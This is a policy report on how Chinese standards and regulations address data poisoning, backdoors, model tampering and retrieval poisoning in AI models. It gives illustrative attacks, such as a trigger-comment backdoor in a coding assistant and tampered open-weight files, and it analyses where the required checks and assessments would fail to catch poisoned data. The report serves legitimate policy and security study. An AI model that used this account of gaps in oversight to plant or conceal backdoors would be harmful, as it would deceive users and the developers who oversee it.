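# How Chinese standards and rules treat data poisoning and model integrity

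## The threats, and which Chinese texts are binding

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, so that the model behaves worse or behaves as the attacker wants. It is one of several attacks on model integrity, which means that a model is the one its developer meant to build and release, with no hidden or unauthorised changes. Chinese officials, laboratories and standards drafters have been writing about such attacks since 2019. Two Chinese national standards that deal with them took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652 covers training data, and under GB/T 45654 providers of generative AI services inspect their models for hidden behaviours. Both are recommended standards and so formally voluntary, but GB/T 45654 feeds into a registration procedure that companies must complete to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

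### How a model learns, and four ways to corrupt it

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then it does the same again, an enormous number of times. With weights θ, training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and an error measure ℓ, training looks for weights that make the average error small:

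L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. Developers usually run this process first on a huge general collection of text (pre-training) and then on a smaller set, often labelled by hand (fine-tuning). The model's behaviour comes from these examples rather than from written rules, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some influence over that behaviour.

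The crudest use of that control is to make the model worse at everything. For example, if a firm trains a spam filter on messages that its users mark as spam or harmless, a rival could open thousands of accounts and mark spam as harmless. The filter would then start letting spam through. The firm would probably notice, because the filter's accuracy would fall on any ordinary test.

Poisoning can also implant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, an attacker could target a coding assistant that learns from public software by publishing files in which one odd comment always comes just before code with a security hole. The trained assistant writes sound code until someone types that comment, and then it writes code with the hole. In the formula, the attacker's files are a tiny part of the sum, but they are the only part that contains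 the trigger, so training can fit them with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. A tester who does not know the trigger therefore finds nothing wrong with the model.

Model tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, code or training process. An attacker who can make such a change does not need to alter the training data. For example, someone might download an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download and modify), edit it to give a false answer about one company's safety record, and upload it again under a nearly identical name. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the edit. Comparing the file with the developer's original would, but it would not expose an insider who altered the training code before the original was made. Tampering, like data poisoning, can also create a backdoor, a term that describes the result regardless of the method used.

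Retrieval poisoning changes the material a chatbot looks up and leaves the model itself alone. Many chatbots search the web or a company's files when a question comes in, and the model writes its answer from the results. If a seller fills the web with fake reviews of a kettle, the chatbot may recommend the kettle. If the pages are taken down, the answer recovers without any change to the model's weights. A related marketing practice, generative engine optimization (GEO), means publishing content designed to change what chatbots say about a product or subject. Inspecting training data or weights would not catch the fake reviews, which matters when judging what a given Chinese clause protects against.

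### Who writes the rules

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts China's cybersecurity and AI security standards. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under the CAC. CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer incidents, is also under the CAC and helps to draft standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecoms and software industries. According to the law firm MoFo, it issued the 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content jointly with the CAC and other agencies. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence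 and counter-intelligence service, is relevant here mainly for its public warnings.

Companies covered by GB/T 45654 also helped draft it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a full translation of the standard by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax among the drafting organisations, along with CNCERT/CC and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

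### From laws down to association standards

Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest. The most relevant here are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. China has been slower to produce a general AI law. In July 2026 the state planning commission was still talking about speeding up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the AI monthly of the law firm Merits & Tree.

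Most of the binding detail is in departmental measures, which one or more ministries issue under the laws. These measures rank below the State Council's administrative regulations, which in turn rank below the laws. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation for the law firm Han Kun, traces the series from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 measures on chatbots that imitate human company. The key text for model integrity is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which are binding even though they are called interim.

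Standards are a separate category. Article 2 of the Standing Committee's Standardization Law, *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), makes the main distinction among them, which AppInChina translates: "Mandatory standards must be implemented. The State encourages adoption of recommended standards." A mandatory national standard has the prefix GB. According to China Justice Observer's summary of the law, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails it. A recommended national standard has the prefix GB/T, where T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended".

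The market regulator set out when a national standard can be mandatory in its Measures for the Administration of Mandatory National Standards, *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020). Article 3 limits mandatory standards to technical requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet the basic needs of economic and social management. Under Article 8, a mandatory standard also needs a named department to supervise it, and that department must be able to punish violations under an existing law, regulation or departmental rule.

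Two Chinese legal scholars, Chen and Liu (2024), argue in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* that even a mandatory (GB) standard is not itself law. In their view, a standard contains technical requirements but no legal rights or duties, and its compulsory force is an "external constraint" that comes from the law invoking it. If they are right, GB and GB/T standards differ less than their labels suggest, because any compulsory force either has comes from law. A GB standard always has that legal backing, while a GB/T standard has it only if a law invokes it.

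China is starting to set mandatory standards for AI. In June 2026 the Standardization Administration ordered one on the basic security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its notice, *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), gives the drafters, including CNCERT/CC, 18 months, so the text should be ready around the end of 2027 if they keep to schedule. The central cyberspace office, the Party body that also operates as the CAC, will be the supervising department.

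TC260 also publishes papers that are not standards. In the preface to a draft guide on using AI securely, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), its secretariat describes one series, the Practice Guides, as "standards-related technical documents" that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. These guides are quick to produce, and MoFo lists one on marking AI-generated content from August 2023, two years before the binding labelling measures took effect. The committee's AI risk framework is also non-binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with its equivalent.

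Association standards, which have the prefix T/, come from industry bodies and are not binding by themselves. (English translators also call them "community" or "group" standards.) They still matter a little because they can incorporate other texts. For example, the Cybersecurity Association of China's guide to generative AI for minors, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), lists GB/T 45654 among its normative references, the documents whose content counts as an indispensable part of the guide. A company that signs up to the guide therefore takes on at least some of that national standard.

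### Shall, should and "for reference"

How binding a clause is depends on both the document's rank and the clause's verb. GB/T 1.1-2020, the national standard for drafting standards, reserves 应 (*ying*, "shall") for requirements and 宜 (*yi*, "should") for recommendations. A company can ignore a recommended standard entirely, but if it claims to conform, it must follow the "shall" clauses.

GB/T 45654 contains both requirements and recommendations. Providers *shall* regularly inspect their models for backdoors, and they *should* store their safety annotation data (examples that people have labelled to teach the model safer answers) separately from other data. Separate storage would presumably make it harder for an intruder to corrupt those examples, but a provider can conform to the standard without it.

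The annexes rank below both sorts. The contents page of the Chinese original, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), marks the two annexes 资料性, "informative", which CSET translates as "for reference". Annex A lists 31 risks in training data and output, and Annex B describes how to test a service. The label is a little misleading, because the body of the standard relies on Annex A to define a requirement. One "shall" clause demands that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output be free of the risks listed there.

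Translators sometimes use "should" for 应 (a requirement) as well as 宜 (a recommendation). When the difference matters, it can be confirmed only in the Chinese text.

### How filing gives a recommended standard force

Filing (备案) is the procedure for having a public generative AI service assessed and registered with the CAC. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover any general chatbot. Providers file through the local cyberspace office. Developers who only call a model that someone else has filed complete a simpler local registration. Once a service or application is online, its operator must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

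The CAC publishes the results every couple of months. Its notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 133 new filings and 224 new registrations for September and October, bringing the totals to 1,245 services and 955 applications. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February. This process is separate from the older filing of algorithms with the central CAC, so a generative product faces what Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call a "dual filing" requirement.

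Standards take effect through the assessment that providers submit when they file. The clearest example is the predecessor of GB/T 45654, a non-binding TC260 technical document of February 2024 that ranks below any national standard. The policy archive AGORA carries an English text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). The Interim Measures, which are binding, lead to filing, and providers who file are to assess themselves against the document, or hire a third party to do it, and submit the report. The assessor marks every provision in four chapters as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable".

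GB/T 45654 says in its introduction that it supports "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation", which puts the national standard in the same place in the chain. That wording is softer than the 2024 instruction to submit a report, and it leaves regulators room to decide how serious the consequences of failing a clause should be. CSET's editors say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry.

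Filing also has a limited scope. GB/T 45654 covers content generation services offered to the public through an interface. It seems to exclude a manufacturer that trains a model for its own production line and a laboratory that posts weights for download without running a service. For both, the standard remains a recommendation, as its GB/T prefix indicates. The 955 registered applications raise a different problem. Each uses a model that another company filed, so a backdoor missed in the first assessment would carry over to every application built on that model.

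### Safety or security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and unforeseen behaviour, and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. Poisoning, backdoors and tampering are security problems in that sense.

The official English title of GB/T 45654 is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's translators used "safety" in the title and most of the text, and explained in a footnote that the drafters are mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. That is a fair reading of the document as a whole, but it fits the backdoor clause badly. The translators do use "security" for code audits and for the separation of training and operating environments. They also titled their translation of the draft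 of GB/T 45652 *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, but called the same standard "Security Specifications" in their translation of GB/T 45654.

CSET's introduction to the draft of GB/T 45652 points out that 安全 (safety or security) in these texts also includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. A provider who reports that its training data are 安全 may mean only that they contain little "illegal and unhealthy information", the standards' term for content that providers must filter out, from subversion to breaches of privacy. The 31 risks listed in Annex A of GB/T 45654 include inciting subversion, age discrimination and unhelpful answers, but not data that an attacker has planted to change the model's behaviour.

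## From white papers to the first generative AI rules, 2019–2024

The list of 31 risks dates from October 2023, when TC260 published draft safety requirements for generative AI services. Chinese experts had by then been writing about poisoned training data for four years, and at least one person who finalised the list had contributed to a publication describing the attack. But the first rules for chatbots dealt mainly with what a chatbot might say. Standards on poisoning and backdoors followed only in 2025.

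### What the 2019 white papers meant by poisoning

In August 2019, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a white paper on AI data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书*. The paper defined data poisoning as adding disguised data or malicious samples to training data, which damages the data's integrity and causes the trained model to make wrong decisions. It described two methods. In "model skewing" (模型偏斜), the attacker contaminates training samples to move the boundary a model draws between categories, so that a malware detector, for example, classes a particular malicious program as harmless. In "misleading feedback" (反馈误导), the attacker feeds a model disguised data through the channel it uses to learn from its users.

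Medicine, transport and finance urgently needed training data, which gave attackers an opportunity. CAICT thought training samples had become the most direct and effective place to attack. It warned that self-driving cars could break traffic rules and that attackers could set off autonomous weapons.

Its recommendations hardly reflect this. The seven groups of recommendations mention contaminated training data once, in a sentence urging earlier detection of risks. CAICT wanted new laws to address excessive data collection, bias, misuse of data and deepfakes. It also conceded that China had concentrated on using AI for security work and had fallen behind on protecting AI from its own data risks. The word "backdoor" appears only in a passage about an Amazon smart speaker, in which Tencent's security team had found a way to eavesdrop remotely through a flaw in the device rather than in a model.

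Two months later, TC260 published its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, written by 29 organisations including Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and IBM's Chinese subsidiary. Like CAICT's paper, it was not binding. It defined poisoning in more statistical terms, as adding "carefully constructed abnormal data" that distorts the probability distribution of the original data and causes errors "under certain conditions". Since the attacker needs access to the training data, TC260 expected poisoning to work best against systems that learn continuously or retrain periodically, such as recommendation systems and spam filters. This reasoning fits the classifiers of 2019 better than today's language models, whose developers gather much of their text from the web, where anyone can publish.

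TC260 also saw a danger in data labelling. Most companies outsourced some of this work to people who had direct access to the raw data and, if badly managed, could steal it, leak it or contaminate the training set. TC260 suggested filtering out abnormal data to defend against poisoning. This helps only if the planted examples look abnormal, which a careful attacker would try to avoid.

The paper's definition of integrity was broader than its account of poisoning. Nothing in an AI system was to be "implanted, tampered with, replaced, or forged" at any stage of its life, whether in the data, the algorithm model, the infrastructure or the finished product. A backdoor would violate that definition, but the paper's risk analysis mentioned only one, which an attacker might embed in a smart speaker's memory chip.

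The industry already knew about backdoors in models. Huawei's own white paper on AI security, *AI安全白皮书*, warns separately about malicious training data and about attackers who implant a backdoor in a model. The vocabulary for the data attack had not yet settled. Huawei called it 药饵攻击, roughly "poisoned bait attack", while CAICT called it 数据投毒, "data poisoning".

TC260 defined robustness as the ability to maintain performance under external interference or in harsh conditions. This definition is reasonable for a driverless car in fog, but it is weak protection against backdoors, because noise and bad weather are unlikely to contain the trigger that activates one.

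At the time China had no official standard for the security of AI itself. TC260's existing work covered things like iris scanners, fingerprint readers and smart door locks. The white paper called for research on poisoned datasets and for standards on the AI supply chain. It also named several standards to write first, including ones on dataset security, data labelling and the trustworthiness of machine learning models. It proposed drafting standards in order of urgency, "driven by security incidents", which probably gave backdoors a lower priority because they cause few visible incidents.

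### The first machine learning standard

CAICT returned to the subject in December 2020 with a technical framework for AI security, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020). It wrote the framework with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and others, under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau, as a guide for companies that wanted to strengthen their defences step by step. Four of the framework's contributors, Jing Huiyun, Zhang Xudong, Wu Yuesheng and Dong Yinpeng, are also among the drafters listed in CSET's translation of a draft national standard on machine learning algorithms (Shangguan, Hu and colleagues).

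That standard became GB/T 42888, *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms*. China's market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration (SAC) issued it as a recommended standard on 6 August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024.

A few months before the standard was published, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (Yao, Shangguan and colleagues, 2023), TC260's second white paper on AI security standards, called it China's first national standard for AI security. According to the white paper, the standard sets security requirements for each stage of a machine learning algorithm's life and for services that use one, and it gives an assessment method for each. An assessor therefore has to follow the algorithm through its development as well as test the finished product. This is the right approach to poisoning in principle, because someone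 who sees only the finished model cannot examine the data that went into it.

Hardly anything obliged a chatbot company to use GB/T 42888. The day before it took effect, TC260 released TC260-003, the technical document companies used to assess themselves when they filed. The Chinese text of TC260-003 does not cite GB/T 42888, even in its bibliography. Its general provisions, in chapter 4, direct providers to carry out other cybersecurity and data security work in line with national standards, which would implicitly include GB/T 42888. But the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a provider could report that it fully met the requirements without consulting GB/T 42888.

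The official documents did not share a vocabulary either. China has had a recommended AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867, since 2022. But in May 2023 Yao and colleagues still complained that different documents defined reliability, explainability and fairness differently, and their long appendix of AI security standards did not include GB/T 41867. TC260-003, the first set of generative AI requirements, takes its terms from GB/T 25069, a general information security glossary, and does not use GB/T 41867 as a reference for poisoning or any other term.

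### How ChatGPT changed the list of risks

About six months after the release of ChatGPT, Yao and colleagues wrote their white paper, which, unlike the 2019 edition, mentions neither poisoning nor backdoors. The six risks they discuss are leaks of users' data, models that nobody can explain, unreliability, misuse, theft of models and data, and a new one, "online ideological security" (网络意识形态安全).

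Yao and colleagues' argument for the new risk also concerns what goes into a model's training. To help a model handle sensitive questions, developers train it on answers they consider correct. Political and ethical questions have no universally accepted answers, so a model trained to suit one country may conflict with the views of another. Yao and colleagues concluded that a model with built-in ideas contrary to China's "social consensus" could harm the country's ideological security.

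This concern is about values that a foreign developer deliberately puts into its model through training data, not about sabotage. The developer intends the model to have these values, so the model's integrity is intact. Testers checking for unwelcome opinions would find the values by questioning the model, but they would miss a backdoor.

In the white paper, Yao and colleagues still asked for guidance on protecting AI services from adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), model theft and supply chain attacks. They also asked for standards on generative AI training data and human labelling. The training data standard appeared as GB/T 45652 in April 2025, more than five years after TC260 first listed dataset security as a priority.

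### Lawful and accurate data in the Interim Measures

The 2023 Interim Measures turned some of these concerns into binding rules. Seven government bodies, led by the CAC, issued them on 10 July, and they took effect that August. Article 7 requires providers to train with data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers must also take effective measures to improve the quality of their training data and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Existing laws on data and cybersecurity continue to apply.

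Article 8 requires developers who label data to write clear and workable labelling rules, check samples of the labels for accuracy and train the labellers. Under Article 19, a provider under inspection must explain where its training data came from, how much there is, what types it includes and how it was labelled.

None of the 24 articles mentions poisoning, backdoors or attacks on a model. The requirement for lawful sources concerns the right to use data or models, and tampered material can easily meet it. A company may lawfully collect a public web page that somebody has filled with planted text, or download a tampered open-weight model under a valid licence.

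The quality duty comes closer to covering data poisoning. A provider that trains on thousands of invented product reviews has arguably failed to make its data truthful. But the duty requires only effective measures to improve the data, not a guaranteed result, and some poisoned data is not false. For example, the files that an attacker plants to backdoor a coding assistant contain real, working code, so no rule about truth or diversity would exclude them.

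The duty to explain data sources might help after an attack, because an investigator with good records could trace a model's strange behaviour back to one dataset. But the measures do not require providers to keep records for that purpose, and knowing where data came from is useful only once somebody has noticed a problem.

### Where the 5 percent limit came from

TC260 translated the Interim Measures into numerical limits. It released a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, on 11 October 2023 and the final version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. Both are non-binding, and both limit illegal and unhealthy information to 5 percent of any one source of training data, but the limit works differently in each.

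The October draft would have required providers to assess every source, blacklist any with more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content, and not train on blacklisted sources. TC260 then dropped the blacklist and split the check in two. Under the final text, a provider *shall* assess a source before collecting from it, and *shall not* collect if the source exceeds the same 5 percent limit. After collection it *shall* check what it received, and *shall not* train on the material if that exceeds the limit. The second check makes sense, since a website can change between inspection and download. An attacker could exploit the same gap, but the provider would still be looking only for illegal or unhealthy content.

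Neither version explains why the figure is 5 percent or defines a "source", so a provider has to decide whether to count a whole website, one forum on it or a large ready-made collection of web pages, and the choice matters a good deal. Suppose a forum contains a million posts, of which 40,000 are abusive. That is 4 percent, so the forum passes. If an attacker then adds 500 polite posts, each pairing the same odd comment with insecure code, the forum still passes. The new posts contain no prohibited content, so the share of abusive posts falls very slightly.

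The 5 percent limit only determines which sources a provider may use. The provider must then filter out all illegal and unhealthy information using keywords, automated classifiers and manual inspection, and the assessor checks the result. Human reviewers examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must be free of the 31 risks. Automated tools check at least a tenth of the whole training set, and at least 98 percent of the items checked must pass. These figures are the same in the draft and the final text.

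One of the 31 risks is spreading "false and harmful information", so reviewers might catch a crude poisoning campaign that floods a source with obvious lies. They would catch it because of its content, so they would probably miss the same campaign if it used plausible, inoffensive language.

The rules on annotation staff are more useful against sabotage, though the drafters seem to have had quality in mind. In CSET's translation of the final text, the same person may not both label and review on one task, and at least one reviewer must approve every item of safety annotation. A dishonest labeller would need a careless or complicit reviewer to get poisoned examples into that set, which partly addresses the insider threat that TC260 described in 2019. For functional annotation, the labelling used to train a model to do its job, reviewers only have to sample each batch, so a few bad examples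 could go unnoticed.

TC260 also tightened the rule on purchased data. The October version required sellers to show that their data was legal. The February version required them to give commitments about its source, quality and security, with supporting documents, and required the provider to review both the data and the documents. Providers were not to use data if the seller could not supply these. This is one of the few places where the text addresses the security of training data separately from its content, but it does not define a secure dataset.

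### Filed models and the supply chain

TC260 narrowed its rule on foundation models, the large general models that other companies adapt for their own products. The October draft barred providers from using an unfiled foundation model for research and development. The final rule instead requires a company that provides a service built on another company's foundation model to use a filed one. Developers can therefore experiment with an unfiled foreign model, but a public chatbot built on it would not conform to the rule.

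For model integrity, this works as a list of approved names. It should keep an obscure model from an unknown uploader out of public services, but it does not ensure that a company is running the same file that the original developer assessed. If an engineer downloads a filed open-weight model from an unofficial site where someone has altered the weights, the model's name is still on the list. TC260-003 does not require providers to check for such changes by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, with one published by the developer.

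The final text also has a supply chain clause that was not in the draft, an addition CSET's editors singled out as notable. Providers *shall* assess the supply chain security of the chips, software, tools and computing power they use to train and run models. The clause tells them to concentrate on "supply continuity and stability", which mainly means continued access to chips, rather than on protection against tampering. The United States tightened its export controls on AI chips on 17 October 2023, six days after the draft came out, which may explain the emphasis. The list omits training data and pre-trained weights, the parts of the supply chain where poisoning would most likely occur.

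Another group of clauses that was not in the October draft draws more on ordinary computer security. Providers *shall* keep the training environment separate from the environment in which the model answers users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. They *shall* regularly audit their development frameworks and code for vulnerabilities, particularly in open-source frameworks, and *shall* back up their data and models. Separation makes it harder for someone who breaks into the public service to reach the training process, and an audit might find malicious training code. A clean backup would let a company restore a model after tampering, if it knew the tampering had occurred.

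These clauses come closest to protecting a model from attack, but the Chinese text contains neither 投毒 (poisoning) nor 后门 (backdoor). The word 攻击 (attack) appears in only one clause, which covers malicious inputs that users send to a running service. The committee had relevant expertise, since Shangguan Xiaoli, one of the main drafters, is also named as an author of the 2019 white paper that defined poisoning and as a drafter of GB/T 42888. It probably kept to content control because it was writing for a filing system that the Interim Measures had set up for that purpose.

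The final version, TC260-003, was weaker than the draft in one respect. The draft would have required a company to repeat its assessment and file again with the regulator after an important model update, whereas TC260-003 calls only for another in-house assessment. The change matters because updates are an obvious opportunity for an insider to introduce a backdoor.

TC260-003 makes specific people answerable for an in-house assessment. The company's legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the assessment as a whole and for its legal part. The overall result can be that the company meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all, but TC260 did not say what a regulator should do with a partial result. Recommendations do not affect the result, and they include two of the measures most relevant to tampering: storing safety annotation data separately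 and using chips that can verify the software they start up with.

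## The 2025 training data standard and its poisoning clause

The word 投毒 (poisoning), which is absent from TC260-003, entered China's national standards for generative AI on 25 April 2025, when SAMR and SAC issued two recommended standards, both mentioning it, on training data and data annotation. The first is GB/T 45652, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), whose lead drafter was Zhongguancun Laboratory, a state laboratory in Beijing. Its only clause on poisoning is a recommendation, and a provider can ignore it and still pass the standard's own assessment. The binding clauses mostly concern the data's content and origin, so they would probably help more in investigating an attack than in preventing one.

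### What the clause covers

Under clause 4 n) of GB/T 45652, providers *should* test their pre-training and fine-tuning data and repair or filter out anything poisoned. The standard describes two attacks. An attacker can lower a model's overall performance by inserting a large quantity of data that is wrongly labelled or unrelated to the model's purpose, or cause wrong outputs for particular inputs by inserting some data with specific features.

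The first description fits the case of the rival who marks spam as harmless. It fits a chatbot less well, because raw web text has no labels to get wrong and hardly any subject is irrelevant to a general-purpose model. The second description covers the coding assistant with a backdoor, where the odd comment is the specific feature, although the word 后门 (backdoor) does not appear. It is probably also broad enough to cover attacks without a trigger phrase, such as planting thousands of pages that teach a model something false about one company.

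The list of attacks is open-ended ("including but not limited to"), but the clause applies only to training data. It therefore doesn't cover a fake kettle review that a chatbot merely looks up, unless a developer later collects that review for training.

The standard defines nine terms, but poisoning is not one of them. The clause also gives no detection method, sample size or pass mark, so providers have to decide for themselves what counts as poisoning and how to test for it. By contrast, the same standard has a full set of numerical requirements for illegal and unhealthy information, including the 5 percent limit and the sampling rules from TC260-003.

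### Passing without looking for poison

The assessment section of GB/T 45652 lists fifteen expected results for the general requirements. Eleven are required for a provider to conform, and the other four are 可选评估项 ("optional assessment items"). All four correspond to "should" clauses. One of them, number 14, is the ability to identify poisoned data and repair or filter it. The others are meeting level three of China's graded cybersecurity protection scheme, making deleted data unrecoverable, and having a dedicated data security team. A provider can therefore pass this part of the assessment without being able to detect poisoned data.

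Even a provider that volunteers for item 14 faces a light examination. The assessor reads the system logs to see whether the provider identified poisoned data and dealt with it. If the logs show no detections, the data may be clean or the detector may not work. An assessor could find out which by planting harmless marked examples and checking whether the provider catches them, but the assessment method doesn't include this step.

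The standard does not explain why its poisoning clause is only a recommendation. The drafters may have been reluctant to require a test that nobody could carry out reliably on billions of documents. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because GB/T 45654, issued on the same day, has a "shall" clause on inspecting models for backdoors, which is arguably no easier.

One binding clause, 4 l), partly fills the gap. It requires providers to regularly assess the security of their training data and respond promptly to security incidents involving it. Sabotage of a dataset is a security incident on any ordinary reading, so a provider that discovers poisoned data probably has to deal with it, though it has no binding duty to look for poisoning in particular.

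GB/T 45652 is also only loosely linked to filing. The introduction to GB/T 45654, in CSET's translation, says only that providers "may" use it with GB/T 45652 when the focus is on training data. CSET had not seen a public full copy of GB/T 45652 by 19 December 2025, seven weeks after it took effect (*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, 2025).

*数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a report for the newspaper China Youth Daily, provides some anecdotal evidence of what companies check. Zhang and Wang interviewed Jiang Cheng, a data annotator with ten years' experience whose team was training a language model. After obtaining open-source data, the team inspects samples by hand and uses a model to score all the data on grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy. Planted lies might lower the accuracy score, but none of the five scores specifically tests for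 poisoning.

### What changed from the 2024 draft

The clause still went further than the draft that TC260 published in April 2024, which is available in English as CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). The draft's overview listed "risks of data poisoning" alongside theft and leaks, but no clause required or recommended detecting it. The closest provision was a general duty to monitor training data, raise an alert if "defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" were found, and respond.

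TC260 apparently thought this was enough to address the threat. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reported on a briefing that the committee's secretariat held for companies on 28 April 2024. It said the draft was meant to mitigate threats "like data poisoning and malicious prompts". The secretariat was recruiting companies for pilot trials, in which they would assess themselves against the drafts with help from a technical support group. The drafters may have added the detection clause because of what they learned in the trials or from public comments, but no published record shows this.

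Other changes loosened some requirements and tightened others. The drafters replaced the duty to monitor data with a duty to assess it "regularly", which sounds less demanding. An assessor checking source information now draws 1,000 items for each type of source, up from 100. The drafters also dropped the requirement that the labelling of fine-tuning data comply with the annotation standard, so a provider can conform to the final version of GB/T 45652 without following that standard.

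### One web page, from collection to training

Suppose a developer collects a tutorial that an attacker wrote on a Chinese programming forum. The code works, but it has a security hole just after an odd comment. The table below shows which provenance records GB/T 45652 requires as the tutorial moves from collection towards training, and some useful information it does not require.

| Step | Required record | Not required |
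|---|---|---|
| Assessing the forum | Result of a check for illegal and unhealthy information | Who can post there |
| Collecting the page | The website's URL | Date of collection, or a hash of the page |
| Preparing the data | The URL of the page or sample, attached as metadata; the filtering method, result and action taken | A copy of the page as it was before processing |
| Assessing authenticity | Evidence that an assessment took place | Any particular method or result |
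| Training | A label for the batch containing the page | Which saved version of the model first learned from that batch |

The tutorial could pass every step, since it contains no prohibited content and its URL is genuine. If somebody later notices that the coding assistant behaves strangely after a certain comment, engineers can search the training data for that comment and use the recorded URLs to trace all the matching samples to one forum. They can then look for other posts by the same account, remove them, and retrain from a version of the model saved before the affected batches, if they have one. Without the URLs, they could remove the samples they had found but would struggle to find others from the same attacker.

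The metadata rule is slightly weaker as written than in the draft, which required metadata for every sample. The final text specifies what metadata must contain "when" a provider adds it. This probably makes little difference in practice, because an assessor who finds sampled web pages without URLs would have to fail the provider.

The standard doesn't require providers to record when they collected a web page, which could matter more. It does require a date for AI-generated text obtained for fine-tuning, along with the service and version that produced it. An attacker can edit or delete a post after the developer has collected it, so that the URL leads to a harmless page or to nothing. A collection date would at least let investigators look for an archived copy from that time.

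For the last step, providers *shall* isolate training data batch by batch and label the batches so that the contents are traceable. The standard does not define a batch. Machine learning engineers often use the word for the few examples a model processes in a single training step, but here it presumably means a much larger set of data. How useful the rule is depends on the batch size. If a developer divides 10 million documents into ten batches, one poisoned page makes a million documents suspect, compared with ten thousand if there are a thousand batches.

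One rule on fine-tuning data may even hinder an investigation. Providers *shall* promptly delete the intermediate and temporary data that filtering produces. This makes sense for privacy, but those files could show whether somebody altered a sample between collection and training.

### Source diversity and the 1 percent rule

Providers *shall* obtain each type of data from several sources, and each source *shall* supply at least 1 percent of that type. Text in each language counts as a separate type, as do code, images, audio and video. The draft required several sources but set no minimum share.

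Taken literally, the 1 percent minimum share limits a provider to 100 sources per type. GB/T 45654, in CSET's translation, defines a data source as "a domain name, a data provider, an open-source training dataset, or the like". If each domain is a source, a developer that collects Chinese text from a million websites cannot comply. The assessment section of GB/T 45652 suggests a looser reading because it applies the 1 percent to 每种数据来源, "each kind of data source", so all websites together might count as one kind and all bought datasets as another.

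On the strict reading, the rule offers some protection. An attacker could not set up an obscure website and wait for developers to collect it, because the site would be too small to qualify. The attacker would have to post on a large site instead, which is often not hard. The loose reading offers no such protection, because the obscure website would count towards the same share as every other site.

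A minimum share is an odd safeguard against poisoning because, unlike a maximum, it doesn't stop one source from dominating. A provider that takes 99 percent of its Chinese text from one source and 1 percent from another conforms to this rule. One percent may also be more than an attacker needs. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (Phoenix Technology, 2026) describes an experiment in which poisoning 0.1 percent of pre-training text left a lasting backdoor.

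### Suppliers' promises and authenticity

As under TC260-003, a provider *shall* review the data it buys and the supplier's commitments about it. The assessor looks for a contract, the commitments and a record of the review. This should discourage careless sellers, and it gives the provider some recourse against dishonest ones. It helps less if someone has tampered with an honest seller's data without the seller noticing.

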